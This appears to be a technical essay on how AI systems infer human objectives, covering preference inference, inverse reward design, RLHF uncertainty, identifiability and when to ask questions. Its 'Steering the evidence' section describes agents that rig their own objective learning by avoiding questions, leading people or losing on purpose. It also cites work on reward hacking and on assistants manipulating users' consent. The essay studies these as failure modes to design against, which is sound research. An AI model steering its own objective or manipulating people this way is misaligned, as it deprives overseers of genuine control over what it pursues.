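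| Evidence | What the person could have chosen | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| The owner prefers one of two photographs of tidied desks | either photograph | the desk in the photograph |
| The owner files a sheet | anything the owner could have done | that same behavior |
| The owner pushes the robot's arm | a push of any size in any direction | the planned movement, bent to fit the push |
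| The owner says "clean up the desk" | anything the owner might have said | all behavior that fits the words |
| The owner leaves the room in a certain state | any state the room could be in | the ways it could have got there |
| A designer writes a reward function | any reward function the designer might have written | the behavior it produces where the designer tests it |

For a *comparison*, the formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If one desk is worth a point more than the other and β is 1, the owner picks it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. A demonstration seems more informative than a comparison, because the person implicitly rejects everything else they could have done. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were better evidence at first, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that which one is more informative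 depends on β. Comparisons are more informative when people are error-prone (low β), because a well-chosen pair leaves out the options that would have revealed nothing.

An owner may give a *correction* by nudging the robot's arm away from a mug. Taken literally, the nudge concerns only the arm's position at that instant. Jeon and colleagues spread the push smoothly over the rest of the planned movement and treat the resulting movement as better than what any other push would have produced. The robot then learns to keep its arm away from mugs in general.

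An *instruction* is evidence partly because of what the person didn't say. In Jeon and colleagues' example, a robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but somebody who wanted it to stand still would have said so. In the desk example, suppose the owner could have said "throw the papers away", "keep the papers" or just "clean up the desk", which fits binning and stacking equally well. With the earlier payoffs and β = 0.2, an owner who wants the papers binned gives the vague instruction with probability 0.26, and one who wants them kept does so with probability 0.23. Hearing it therefore raises the robot's probability that the owner wants them binned only from 0.60 to 0.63. The calculation assumes that the owner was thinking about the papers at all. If they had forgotten about them, they weren't choosing among those three sentences, and the vague one is even weaker evidence.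 Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can get the options wrong, because it never sees them.

The *state of a room* is evidence of what people want because they have already arranged it to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Nobody told the robot to avoid breaking the vase, but the owner has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if the owner didn't care about it. For each candidate reward function, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have led to the room's current state.

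A robot can also infer what to change from how people have left their surroundings. Shah and colleagues' algorithm inferred from apples in a basket that the owner wanted apples picked, so the robot picked more. In a room with a toy train, a rule that penalized every change made the robot break the train to stop it from moving, while their algorithm left the train alone. The algorithm failed when a vase stood somewhere the owner had no reason to walk. The vase would have been intact whether or not the owner cared about it, so the robot had no evidence that it should avoid the vase and walked through it. The algorithm also needs a model of how the world works and a list of features that might matter, because otherwise it can't distinguish what people arranged on purpose from what happened by accident.

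To combine several pieces of evidence, the robot multiplies their likelihoods, each with its own β. This is correct only if the choices are independent given the objective. If the owner files ten sheets in one armful, the robot should count that as one choice, because counting it as ten would make the robot far too confident.

### A designer's reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot should treat even a written objective as one more observation of what its designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to fetch a pot of gold. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching the gold quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never considered. The score her reward function gives lava is therefore accidental, and a robot that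 takes the function literally may drive into it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write reward functions that work well where they test them:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behavior it produces in the test world)

Alice's test world had no lava, so a true reward of −100, 0 or +100 for crossing lava would have made no difference to anything the robot did there. Alice would have been equally likely to write the same reward function in all three cases. Her reward function is therefore good evidence about grass but no evidence about lava, so the robot's belief about lava stays the same as its prior.

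That belief doesn't protect a robot that maximizes expected reward. If the prior is symmetric, the possible rewards for lava average out to zero, and the robot drives in anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample reward functions from its belief and score each square of the map using whichever function gave it the lowest reward. The functions need a common reference point, because adding a constant to one doesn't change which behavior is optimal under it but can change which function gives the lowest score. In their tests, the best reference point was the average of what the robot encountered in the test world, which makes the robot prefer familiar ground.

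In the experiment, the test world was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the world the robot entered afterward was 5% lava. When the robot had a separate reading for each type of terrain, the method reliably kept it off the lava. In a harder version, it saw only 50 numbers for each square, none of which meant "lava". It still usually avoided lava if Alice had written her rewards in terms of those numbers. It did worse if she had based her rewards on a program that first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it had to find rewards for the raw numbers that would match the behavior produced by the labels and also work out how unsure to be about those rewards.

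The same reasoning helps with the desk. If the designer gave the robot a point for each item it removed and tested it only on desks with mugs and cables, the robot has learned nothing about papers, even though papers are items. But like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, a robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer follow-up questions to work better.

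### Language models and the single score

A language model has a much more informative prior than the desk robot. Its training text includes many descriptions of what people keep, throw away and regret throwing away, so it can guess that a tax record matters more than a takeout menu before it has any information about the owner.

Developers then adjust the model's behavior with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to score each answer so that the difference in scores predicts which one people choose. The prediction uses the comparison formula above, usually with β fixed at 1. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from how it wrote before.

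The standard reward model gives each answer a single score, which discards information about how raters' preferences differ and how much evidence there is. If 60% of raters prefer the answer "bin the papers" to "keep the papers", the fitted difference in scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This difference is the same whether everyone slightly prefers binning or whether 60% strongly want the papers binned and 40% strongly want them kept. It is also the same after ten comparisons as after ten thousand.

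*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four methods for putting a margin of error on the scores given to answers. The simplest trains several small scoring networks on the same data from different random starts and uses their disagreement as the margin. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so two networks can agree about every pair of answers while their scores differ by a constant, which wrongly widens the margin. The researchers therefore had to push the scores toward an average of zero.

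*RewardUQ* compares methods for putting margins of error on the scores a model gives to answers. The models were trained on three sets of human and AI preferences, with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each, and a prediction counted as confident only if the two answers' margins didn't overlap. No method was best everywhere, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Most earlier work had started from a general language model, but one already trained to score answers would have worked better. On average, the predicted probabilities were within about 0.1 of the actual frequencies. *RewardUQ* doesn't test whether better margins lead to better behavior once a language model is trained on the scores.

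There is some evidence that changing how a reward is calculated can make agents less likely to exploit its flaws. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces a reward when the agent's own value estimates disagree or when human raters do. This cut the number of times agents exploited a faulty reward by up to 93.6%, though the tests used simple decision problems and simulated robots rather than language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies language models. It splits the score into a few separate factors so that irrelevant ones, such as an answer's length, have less influence, and reports that models then exploit the score less.

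An agent that tracks its uncertainty about the reward isn't necessarily cautious. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that one natural Bayesian treatment raises the score of uncertain answers, because it averages the exponential of the reward instead of the reward itself. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be worth 0 or −2. Its average is −1, but with the scaling constant set to 1, this method scores it at log((e⁰ + e⁻²)/2), or about −0.57. The language model would therefore favor it over an answer that is certainly worth −1. If high scores often come from errors in the reward model, uncertain answers should be scored lower instead.

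### Guessing what nobody has said

A reward model learns what raters like on average, but an agent may need to learn what one person wants. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can infer an individual's unstated preferences. It collected 28 to 44 days of daily logs from 42 people, who also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences in areas such as food, leisure and work. Fifty-four models then predicted the answers.

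| What the model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing among four choices | 25% |
| Nothing about the person, average of 54 models | 34.8% |
| The full logs, average of 54 models | 47.2% |
| The full logs, best model | 55.0% |
| The logs, a profile and a vague summary of the survey answers, best model (GPT-6 Astra) | 73.2% |

The second row measures the prior, and shows that knowing about people in general improves the score by about ten points over guessing. Observing one person for a month adds about twelve more. Adding a written profile of the person to the logs gained only another 3.5 points on average, so behavior was the more useful evidence.

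About half the events in the logs are synthetic. The researchers generated them to fill gaps and to show people acting on some of the preferences, which probably makes the task easier than it would be in real life. When they removed these events for four of the models, accuracy with the full logs fell by 2 to 11 points.

How a system handles a long history may matter as much as the size of its model. On another test of implicit preferences, *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters and a special memory scored 62.9, while the much larger GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6. The smaller model's score fell to 51.9 when the history was four times as long.

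Models do better when the clue is in the request itself. *AURA* (2026) uses 100 requests whose wording hides what the person needs. A system that took the requests literally covered 22% of the hidden needs, an ordinary agent covered 73%, and an agent that explicitly inferred the person's intent first covered 80%, so most of the improvement came without explicit inference. In a further test with no worked examples in the prompt, the advantage of inferring intent first was small enough to be due to chance. All these tests used GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model by late 2026.

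In *JARVIS-Bench*, a model that declined to answer got no credit, so guessing was always the better strategy. The accuracy figures measure how often a model's best guess is right, but not how well it can distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones. A robot that is right about the papers 55% of the time could still be a good assistant if it could identify which of its guesses were likely to be wrong.

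## What the evidence cannot settle, and how an agent can bias it

The desk robot could correct some of its guesses by watching its owner for longer, but it could never correct all of them this way. An objective is *identifiable* from a given kind of evidence if enough of that evidence would determine it. Behavior is often not enough to identify an objective, because people with different objectives can act identically.

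### Different rewards, same behavior

The extreme case is the reward of zero everywhere, which Ng and Russell had to avoid. Every policy is optimal under it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, so it fits anything an expert does. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions another trivial fit, which gives a positive reward to whatever the expert did in each state and zero to everything else.

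A robot could rule out such silly answers, but others are harder to dismiss. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a family of changes to a reward function, called *potential shaping*, leaves the best behavior unchanged. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is zero for states that end the task and can be anything for the others. Shaping then adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each move.

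In this three-state check, the papers can be on the desk, in a tray or in the cabinet, where the task ends. Taking them straight to the cabinet is worth only 5 to the owner, because it interrupts other work. Putting them in the tray is worth 0, but filing them from there later is worth 10. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potentials are 2 for the desk, 20 for the tray and 0 for the cabinet.

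| Move | Original reward | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk to cabinet | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| Desk to tray | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 | 16 |
| Tray to cabinet | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |
| Leave in tray for one step | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 | −2 |

With the original rewards, the direct route is worth 5 and the route through the tray is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. With the new ones, they are worth 3 and 16 − 0.9 × 10 = 7. Both totals fall by 2, the potential of the desk, so the tray route is still worth 4 more. The owner also still files the papers rather than leaving them in the tray forever, because filing is worth 10 more in both cases (10 against 0 originally, and −10 against −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20 afterward).

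The same thing happens in general because the additions cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms drop out. Later terms cancel in the same way until only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the person started and not on what they did. So an owner who likes filing and one who loves trays and hates filing would handle the papers identically.

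Shaping preserves the best behavior in every environment. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, adds that it is the only additive change to the reward that does so, under a technical assumption about the dynamics. Cao and colleagues point out that, within a single environment, many other changes also preserve the best behavior.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would remain unknown after unlimited evidence of various kinds. They treat a source of evidence as a function f that turns a reward function into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can separate R₁ from R₂. These are some of their results:

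| Evidence | What stays open with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Behavior of someone who always chooses best | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| Behavior of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for moves that no episode can reach |
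| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the overall scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

Noisy comparisons leave less uncertainty about the objective than error-free ones, because mistakes are evidence of how far apart two options are in value. This holds only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly.

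The leftover ambiguity often doesn't matter. If g is what the robot needs to compute, such as the best policy, the ambiguity is harmless when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). A robot that only has to deal with the papers in the same room needn't know whether its owner likes filing or likes trays, because the best policy is the same. Skalse and colleagues found that most sources are good enough for finding the best policy. Error-free comparisons are an exception when chance is involved. If the owner ranks filing above stacking and stacking above losing the papers, the values could be 10, 1 and 0, or 10, 9 and 0. A sorting machine that files the papers half the time and loses them half the time is worth 5 on average, which is better than stacking if stacking is worth 1 and worse if it is worth 9.

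The ambiguity can also become harmful when the robot moves to a new environment. Suppose the owner throws cables toward a box, and half of them land on the floor. The owner's behavior depends only on the average value of a throw. If that average is 1, a cable in the box could be worth 4 and one on the floor −2, or the other way around. A robot that never misses would get 4 per throw under one reward function and −2 under the other, and it can't learn from the owner's behavior which is right. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward function learned from such behavior could assign an action any average value. The result requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads, as well as on the action itself.

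### Watching in more than one environment

A change of circumstances can also supply the missing evidence. For example, a second person might have the same rewards as the desk's owner but be much less patient, with a discount factor of 0.3. If the original rewards are right, the direct route is worth 5 to this person and the tray route only 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the papers go straight to the cabinet. If the tray-loving rewards are right, the direct route is worth 3 and the tray route at least 16 − 0.3 × 10 = 13, so this person takes the tray route. Watching which route this person takes therefore shows which of the two explanations is right.

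Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this for noisily rational people. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. A person's behavior gives only 30 independent facts about them, because the probabilities of the 4 actions in each state must add up to one. That leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one per state. Observing the person in a second environment, or with a different discount factor, gives 30 more facts, which is usually enough to determine the rewards except for a harmless constant added to all of them.

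I say "usually" because the method works only for some pairs of environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that it fails if some change to the rewards, other than adding a constant, counts as potential shaping in both environments. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that a learner who sees optimal behavior in suitably chosen environments can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant.

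These theorems depend on strong assumptions. The people (or the one person in two settings) must have the same reward function. The learner must know how each environment works, how heavily each person discounts the future, how noisy their choices are and what they would do in every state. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating people's behavior become large errors in the reward. The standard results also assume that people discount at a constant rate, according to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), but many people who would wait an extra day for a larger reward next month won't do so today.

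### When the person may not be rational

So far the robot has known how its owner turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function together with a *planner*, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Suppose the owner files every sheet. Here are three explanations:

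- The owner wants the papers kept and always picks the best action.
- The owner wants the papers gone and always picks the worst action.
- The owner files papers out of habit and would do so whatever they wanted.

Each explanation fits the behavior perfectly. Reversing the sign of every reward turns the best action into the worst, so a person who reliably picks the worst action under the reversed rewards does exactly what a rational person would do under the original ones. This is true in every environment, so the method of the previous section can't help. The habit explanation can also cover every environment, since a habit in this sense is a complete list of what to do in each situation. Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner. The robot is then no better off than with a display that might be wrong in any way, and the same worst-case bound on its regret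 applies.

The usual remedy for too many hypotheses is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function together by program length, as in AIXI, and argued that this picks the wrong pairs:

1. Any pair that explains the owner's behavior is enough to compute that behavior, so it can't be much simpler than the behavior itself.
2. Once a program can compute the behavior, a few more lines turn it into a habit with a reward of zero, or into a rational person whose reward is 1 for whatever they happen to do. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
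3. The anti-rational explanation takes only a couple of minus signs more than the true one.
4. The true pair is probably longer, because it has to describe exactly how each bias distorts each choice. People will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant large number, for instance, and the true pair has to include why this affects chocolate more than wine.

They proved the first three steps for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture with some evidence behind it. Even if it is false, the third step means that an agent can't use simplicity to distinguish what people want from its exact opposite.

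Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that people routinely judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation. A robot could start with some of these. Suppose it gives *bin* a probability of 0.6 and *keep* 0.4, as before, and assumes a 1% chance that the owner is perfectly anti-rational. One filed sheet leaves two possibilities: a rational owner who wants the papers kept (0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396) and an anti-rational one who wants them binned (0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006). The probability of *keep* rises to 0.985. A thousand more filed sheets would leave it there, because either owner would file every one of them, so the remaining doubt depends on the assumed 1%.

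That makes the argument less alarming in practice than in theory, since hardly anyone thinks office workers might be perfectly anti-rational. The difficult cases are ordinary ones, such as when papers have been on the desk for a month and the owner may like having them there or may be procrastinating. The robot could ask, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which just changing the order of the questions changed how people described their own values.

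### Small errors in a model of a person

A model of a person is *misspecified* if the truth is not among the possibilities it allows. Skalse and colleagues note that this is common in practice, and more data can make matters worse.

Suppose the owner wants the papers gone, but the cabinet is within reach and the bin is across the room. Out of 100 sheets, the owner files 55 and bins 45. The robot uses the noisily rational model with β = 1 and knows nothing about the walk to the bin. Filed and binned sheets cancel out one for one, and the ten extra filed sheets each multiply the odds in favor of *keep* by e², or e²⁰ in all. The robot ends up favoring the wrong objective by more than 300 million to one. If the bin had been a little closer and the owner had filed 45 sheets and binned 55, the robot would have been even surer of the right objective.

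There was a warning in the data. The model predicts that the owner will file about 88 sheets in 100 under *keep* and 12 under *bin*, and 55 is nowhere near either. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list with each other, so the robot's belief doesn't reveal that both are bad. A robot can catch this sort of error by checking whether its favorite hypothesis predicts behavior well, and treating its confidence as worthless if not. (The check is no use against the anti-rational explanation, which predicts behavior perfectly.)

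Wrong assumptions about planning cause similar problems. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume the person cares only about immediate reward. If the owner chose the tray over the cabinet, such a method would infer that the owner likes papers in trays. A robot that plans ahead with that objective might leave the papers there.

### Steering the evidence

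An agent that learns its objective while it works can influence the evidence it receives, because it decides whom to ask, when and in what words. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that an agent could ask people when they are tired, word its questions ambiguously or lead people toward the answer that suits it. Whether it has any reason to do so depends on how its designer set up the learning.

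His example, "cake or death", is named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks the right objective is equally likely to be baking cakes or causing deaths. Each cake is worth one point under *cake*, and each death one point under *death*. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which objective is right.

If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average. If it asks, it will be told "cake" half the time and score 1, and "death" half the time and score 3. The average is 2, so it should ask.

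This can go wrong in two ways. In the naive version, the agent judges its later actions by its present, undecided values. By those values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking leads to each outcome half the time, so it seems to be worth only 1. The agent doesn't ask, because 1 is less than the 1.5 it assigns to three deaths.

In the sophisticated version, the agent correctly judges its later actions by its later values, but it knows the answer will be "cake". Asking is therefore worth 1, while if it doesn't ask, its values still count as undecided and three deaths are worth 1.5. So it avoids the question and causes the deaths. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have been willing to give up some value for the chance to ask.

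The agent mistakenly treats the answer as changing the right objective rather than as evidence about it. If the agent knows what the answer would be, it should already believe that answer. Under the corresponding rule, which Armstrong calls *conservation of expected ethics*, the expected probability of every candidate objective u after any action a must equal its current probability. Asking can move the probability of *cake* from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the agent must consider those two results equally likely.

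Even this isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and it will find out which is which before acting. Without further advice it will make three of the easy one, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now a reliable source is about to tell it that the right objective is the harder one. After hearing that, it would make one of the hard thing and earn 1, so it would rather not hear. Yet the probability of *cake* is 0.5 either way, and the rule is satisfied. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold conditional on every fact h:

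E[ P(u | h, a) ] = P(u | h)

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turned these ideas into general conditions. Its example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and takes a parent's answer as final. Success is worth 10 to a would-be banker and 1 to a would-be doctor. The child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child asks the mother. The child would ask her even if doing so reduced the reward by 1 under both objectives, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. Asking her would then give 1 less reward than asking the father, whichever objective is right, so the child would be accepting a certain loss to end up with an easier goal.

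A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent expects to end up with the same average reward function whatever policy it follows. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can affect what it learns about that function but not which function is right. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the answer without changing it.

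Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program whose side depends on a coin flip. It normally earns a point if its own side wins, but before the flip it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. Whether or not it switches, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable. The program still switches, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

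In the simulations, an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" never asked either of them. This left its objective formally undecided, and it went for the banker's money. It valued this at 4.9, but under the right objective it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9.

Their remedy is to tie the objective to something the agent can't change, such as the contents of Bostrom's sealed envelope, which are fixed before the agent starts. If somebody will instead fill in the envelope an hour from now, the agent could write the message itself. But the agent can safely aim for whatever somebody *would have* written in an hour if nobody had turned it on, because a message it forges is no evidence about what that message would have been.

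This approach requires someone to define the hypothetical case precisely and correctly in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants to be able to fix mistakes later therefore has to accept some risk that the agent will influence the corrections.

### What if there is no single objective?

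Every method so far assumes that the owner has one true objective θ, even if it is hard to find. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that people often have no such objective. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. MacAskill and colleagues' Alice doesn't know how much weight her duties to strangers deserve, and on Berlin's view some such questions have no right answer. A company that moderates online posts has to balance free expression against safety and accuracy, and better data wouldn't reveal the correct weights because none exist.

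Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make this point more technically in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, a person prefers one or finds them equally good. People who rate language models' answers usually have to pick one of two, even when they can't compare them. They may then pick differently on different days, and a machine that assumes complete preferences will treat this inconsistency as irrational.

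A small example shows what goes wrong. The owner cares about tidiness and about having the papers to hand:

| Arrangement | Tidiness | Access |
|---|---|---|
| A: labeled folder on a clear desk | 3 | 2 |
| B: papers spread out within reach | 1 | 3 |
| C: unlabeled heap in a drawer | 2 | 1 |

A is better than C in both ways, so the owner always picks A over C. The owner can't compare B with either A or C and, if forced to choose, in effect flips a coin. In a noisily rational model, a 50–50 split means equal value, so A would equal B and B would equal C. A would then have to equal C, but the owner never picks C over A. No single score fits these choices, whatever the value of β.

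A *set* of two utility functions does fit, one for tidiness and one for access. The owner prefers an option only if both functions rank it higher. A robot that learned this set would rule out C and leave the choice between A and B open.

Spizzirri replies that the robot still has to do something. It can weight the two scores, which brings back the common measure. It can choose arbitrarily, but then it can no longer be said to follow the owner's values. Or it can ask every time, which is impractical for a system that makes millions of decisions. The objection to arbitrary choice seems too strong. A robot that flips a coin between A and B violates none of the owner's preferences, whereas one that had learned a single score might have picked C. But the robot does need to remember what it has turned down. Otherwise it could swap A for B one day and B for C the next, with each swap looking acceptable,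 and end up with C, which is plainly worse than A.

The robot also has to distinguish an owner who is undecided from one whose preference it hasn't learned yet. Asking settles the matter only if the owner has a preference, because an undecided owner will just choose at random again.

Preferences also change, sometimes because of the machine. Spizzirri describes an assistant that builds a rapport with its users, who then consent to things they would otherwise have refused. He concludes that a fixed description of what people value will go out of date, and that a system's values have to keep developing. But if the objective follows whatever the owner comes to want, the robot can influence it. The robot could make its job easier by talking the owner out of caring about the papers. Tying the objective to what the owner would have wanted without the robot prevents this, but then the robot must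 also ignore an owner who has tried its filing system and likes it. Somebody has to decide which changes of mind count, and the owner's behavior alone isn't enough to decide this, because a persuaded owner and a manipulated one may act the same way.

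## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

The robot might learn something by asking the owner one question that it could not learn from a month of watching. But the owner has to stop working to answer, and a robot that asks about every paperclip isn't much help. It needs a way to tell which questions justify the interruption.

### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing than if it chooses now. As before, the robot gives *bin* a probability of 0.6, binning the papers is worth +10 or −10, and stacking them is worth +1 either way. If the robot acts at once, its best option is to bin the papers, which is worth 2 on average. If it asks first and the owner answers truthfully, it will bin the papers and score 10 with probability 0.6, or stack them and score 1 with probability 0.4:

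0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4

The question is worth 6.4 − 2 = 4.4 points, so the robot should ask if interrupting the owner costs less than that.

Owners don't always answer accurately, perhaps because they are thinking of a different pile. Suppose the answer is right 80% of the time, whatever the truth is:

- With probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, the owner says "bin". The probability of *bin* rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, and binning is worth 7.14.
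- With probability 0.44, the owner says "keep". The probability of *bin* falls to 0.27, so the robot stacks the papers for 1 point.

The average is 0.56 × 7.14 + 0.44 × 1 = 4.44, so the question is worth 2.44. An error rate of one in five removes nearly half its value. If the owner is right only 55% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the robot would bin the papers even after hearing "keep".

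Even a question that would get a true answer is worth nothing if no possible answer would change what the agent does. Suppose the robot could ask whether the papers are more than a year old, and considers "yes" and "no" equally likely. A "yes" would raise the probability of *bin* to 0.64 and a "no" would lower it to 0.56. Both are above 0.55, the point at which binning beats stacking, so the robot would bin the papers either way and score no better, despite knowing more about the owner's wishes.

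The value of asking falls as the robot becomes more confident, but it also depends on the stakes. If the probability p of *bin* is above 0.55, a truthful answer is worth 11 × (1 − p) points, which is only 0.011 points for a robot that is 99.9% sure. If that robot would lose 10,000 points instead of 10 for binning papers the owner wanted, it would stack the papers, and asking would be worth about 9 points.

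Sometimes the agent can get the answer by waiting. Suppose the owner will sort through the papers this evening anyway, and binning them then is worth 9 instead of 10 because the desk has been cluttered all day. If the robot stacks them now and finishes the job later, it expects 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8, which is far better than binning them now. Asking now would add only 0.6. Waiting helps only if more evidence will arrive. If the owner never sorts the papers, the robot gets only the 1 point for stacking them.

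### When nobody can answer

If the owner is on a plane and the papers can't wait, a robot that maximizes its average reward throws them away. A designer who finds that too bold can give the robot a more cautious rule. Several such rules would make it stack the papers instead, but they have different drawbacks.

The robot could restrict itself to actions that are acceptable under every candidate objective, for example those that never score below zero. This rule allows stacking the papers but not binning them. It lowers the robot's score by one point on average, and by nine whenever the owner did want the papers gone. The rule also gets harder to follow as the list of objectives grows. If one more possible owner can't bear to see anything left on the desk, the rule forbids stacking too, and the robot has no permitted action.

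Choosing the action with the best worst case always gives the robot an action, but a robot that is 99% sure the owner wants the papers binned still stacks them, and scores 8.8 points less on average than it would by binning them. A milder rule, *minimax regret*, compares each action with the best one for each thing the owner might want, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Binning could fall short by 11 points and stacking by 9, so the robot stacks. If wrongly binning the papers scored −7 instead of −10, the largest shortfalls would be 8 and 9, and the robot would bin them, although the plain worst-case rule would still choose stacking.

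A *side-effect penalty* subtracts points for changes to the world, especially permanent ones. With a penalty of λ for throwing the papers away, binning beats stacking only if p is above (11 + λ)/20. A penalty of 4 therefore raises the confidence the robot needs from 55% to 75%. A penalty of 9 stops it from binning the papers even if the owner has told it to. The designer has to set the penalty on the same scale as an objective that nobody has fully stated, and also has to say which changes count. (A rule that counted every change was what made an earlier robot break a toy train.)

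| Rule | 60% sure of *bin* | 99% sure of *bin* | Average points given up at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | bins | bins | 0 |
| Acceptable under every objective | stacks | stacks | 8.8 |
| Best worst case | stacks | stacks | 8.8 |
| Penalty of 4 for permanent changes | stacks | bins | 0 |

The agent has a safe option here because stacking is harmless and easy to undo. A nurse's assistant that doesn't know whether a patient should get a drug today may have no such option, because withholding the drug could be as bad as giving it.

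### Testing whether agents ask the right questions

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models ask about what matters. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans and scheduling nurses. The agent gets a short request and some incomplete records. An operator knows facts that are in neither, such as that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. Optimization software uses minimax regret to calculate how much each missing fact matters, so nobody has to judge the quality of the questions.

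In a candy-blending task, an outdated price for glucose syrup made the best possible profit look $450 too high, but the best recipe was the same at either price, so asking about the price would not have helped. An outdated price for maltose did change the recipe. The value of a fact can also depend on what else the agent knows. In a ride-sharing task, not knowing vehicle 1's return time could make the result 35% worse if the agent had only the records, but less than 1% worse if it knew everything else. Not knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference with only the records, but could make the result 14% worse once the agent knew the other facts. An agent therefore has to re-rank its questions as it learns more.

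To see how real operators behave, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. They used these sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, and tested four models with it on all 43 tasks. With facts missing, the models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks. When the models had all the facts from the start, that fell to between 5% and 28%, so most of the failures came from not knowing what the problem was.

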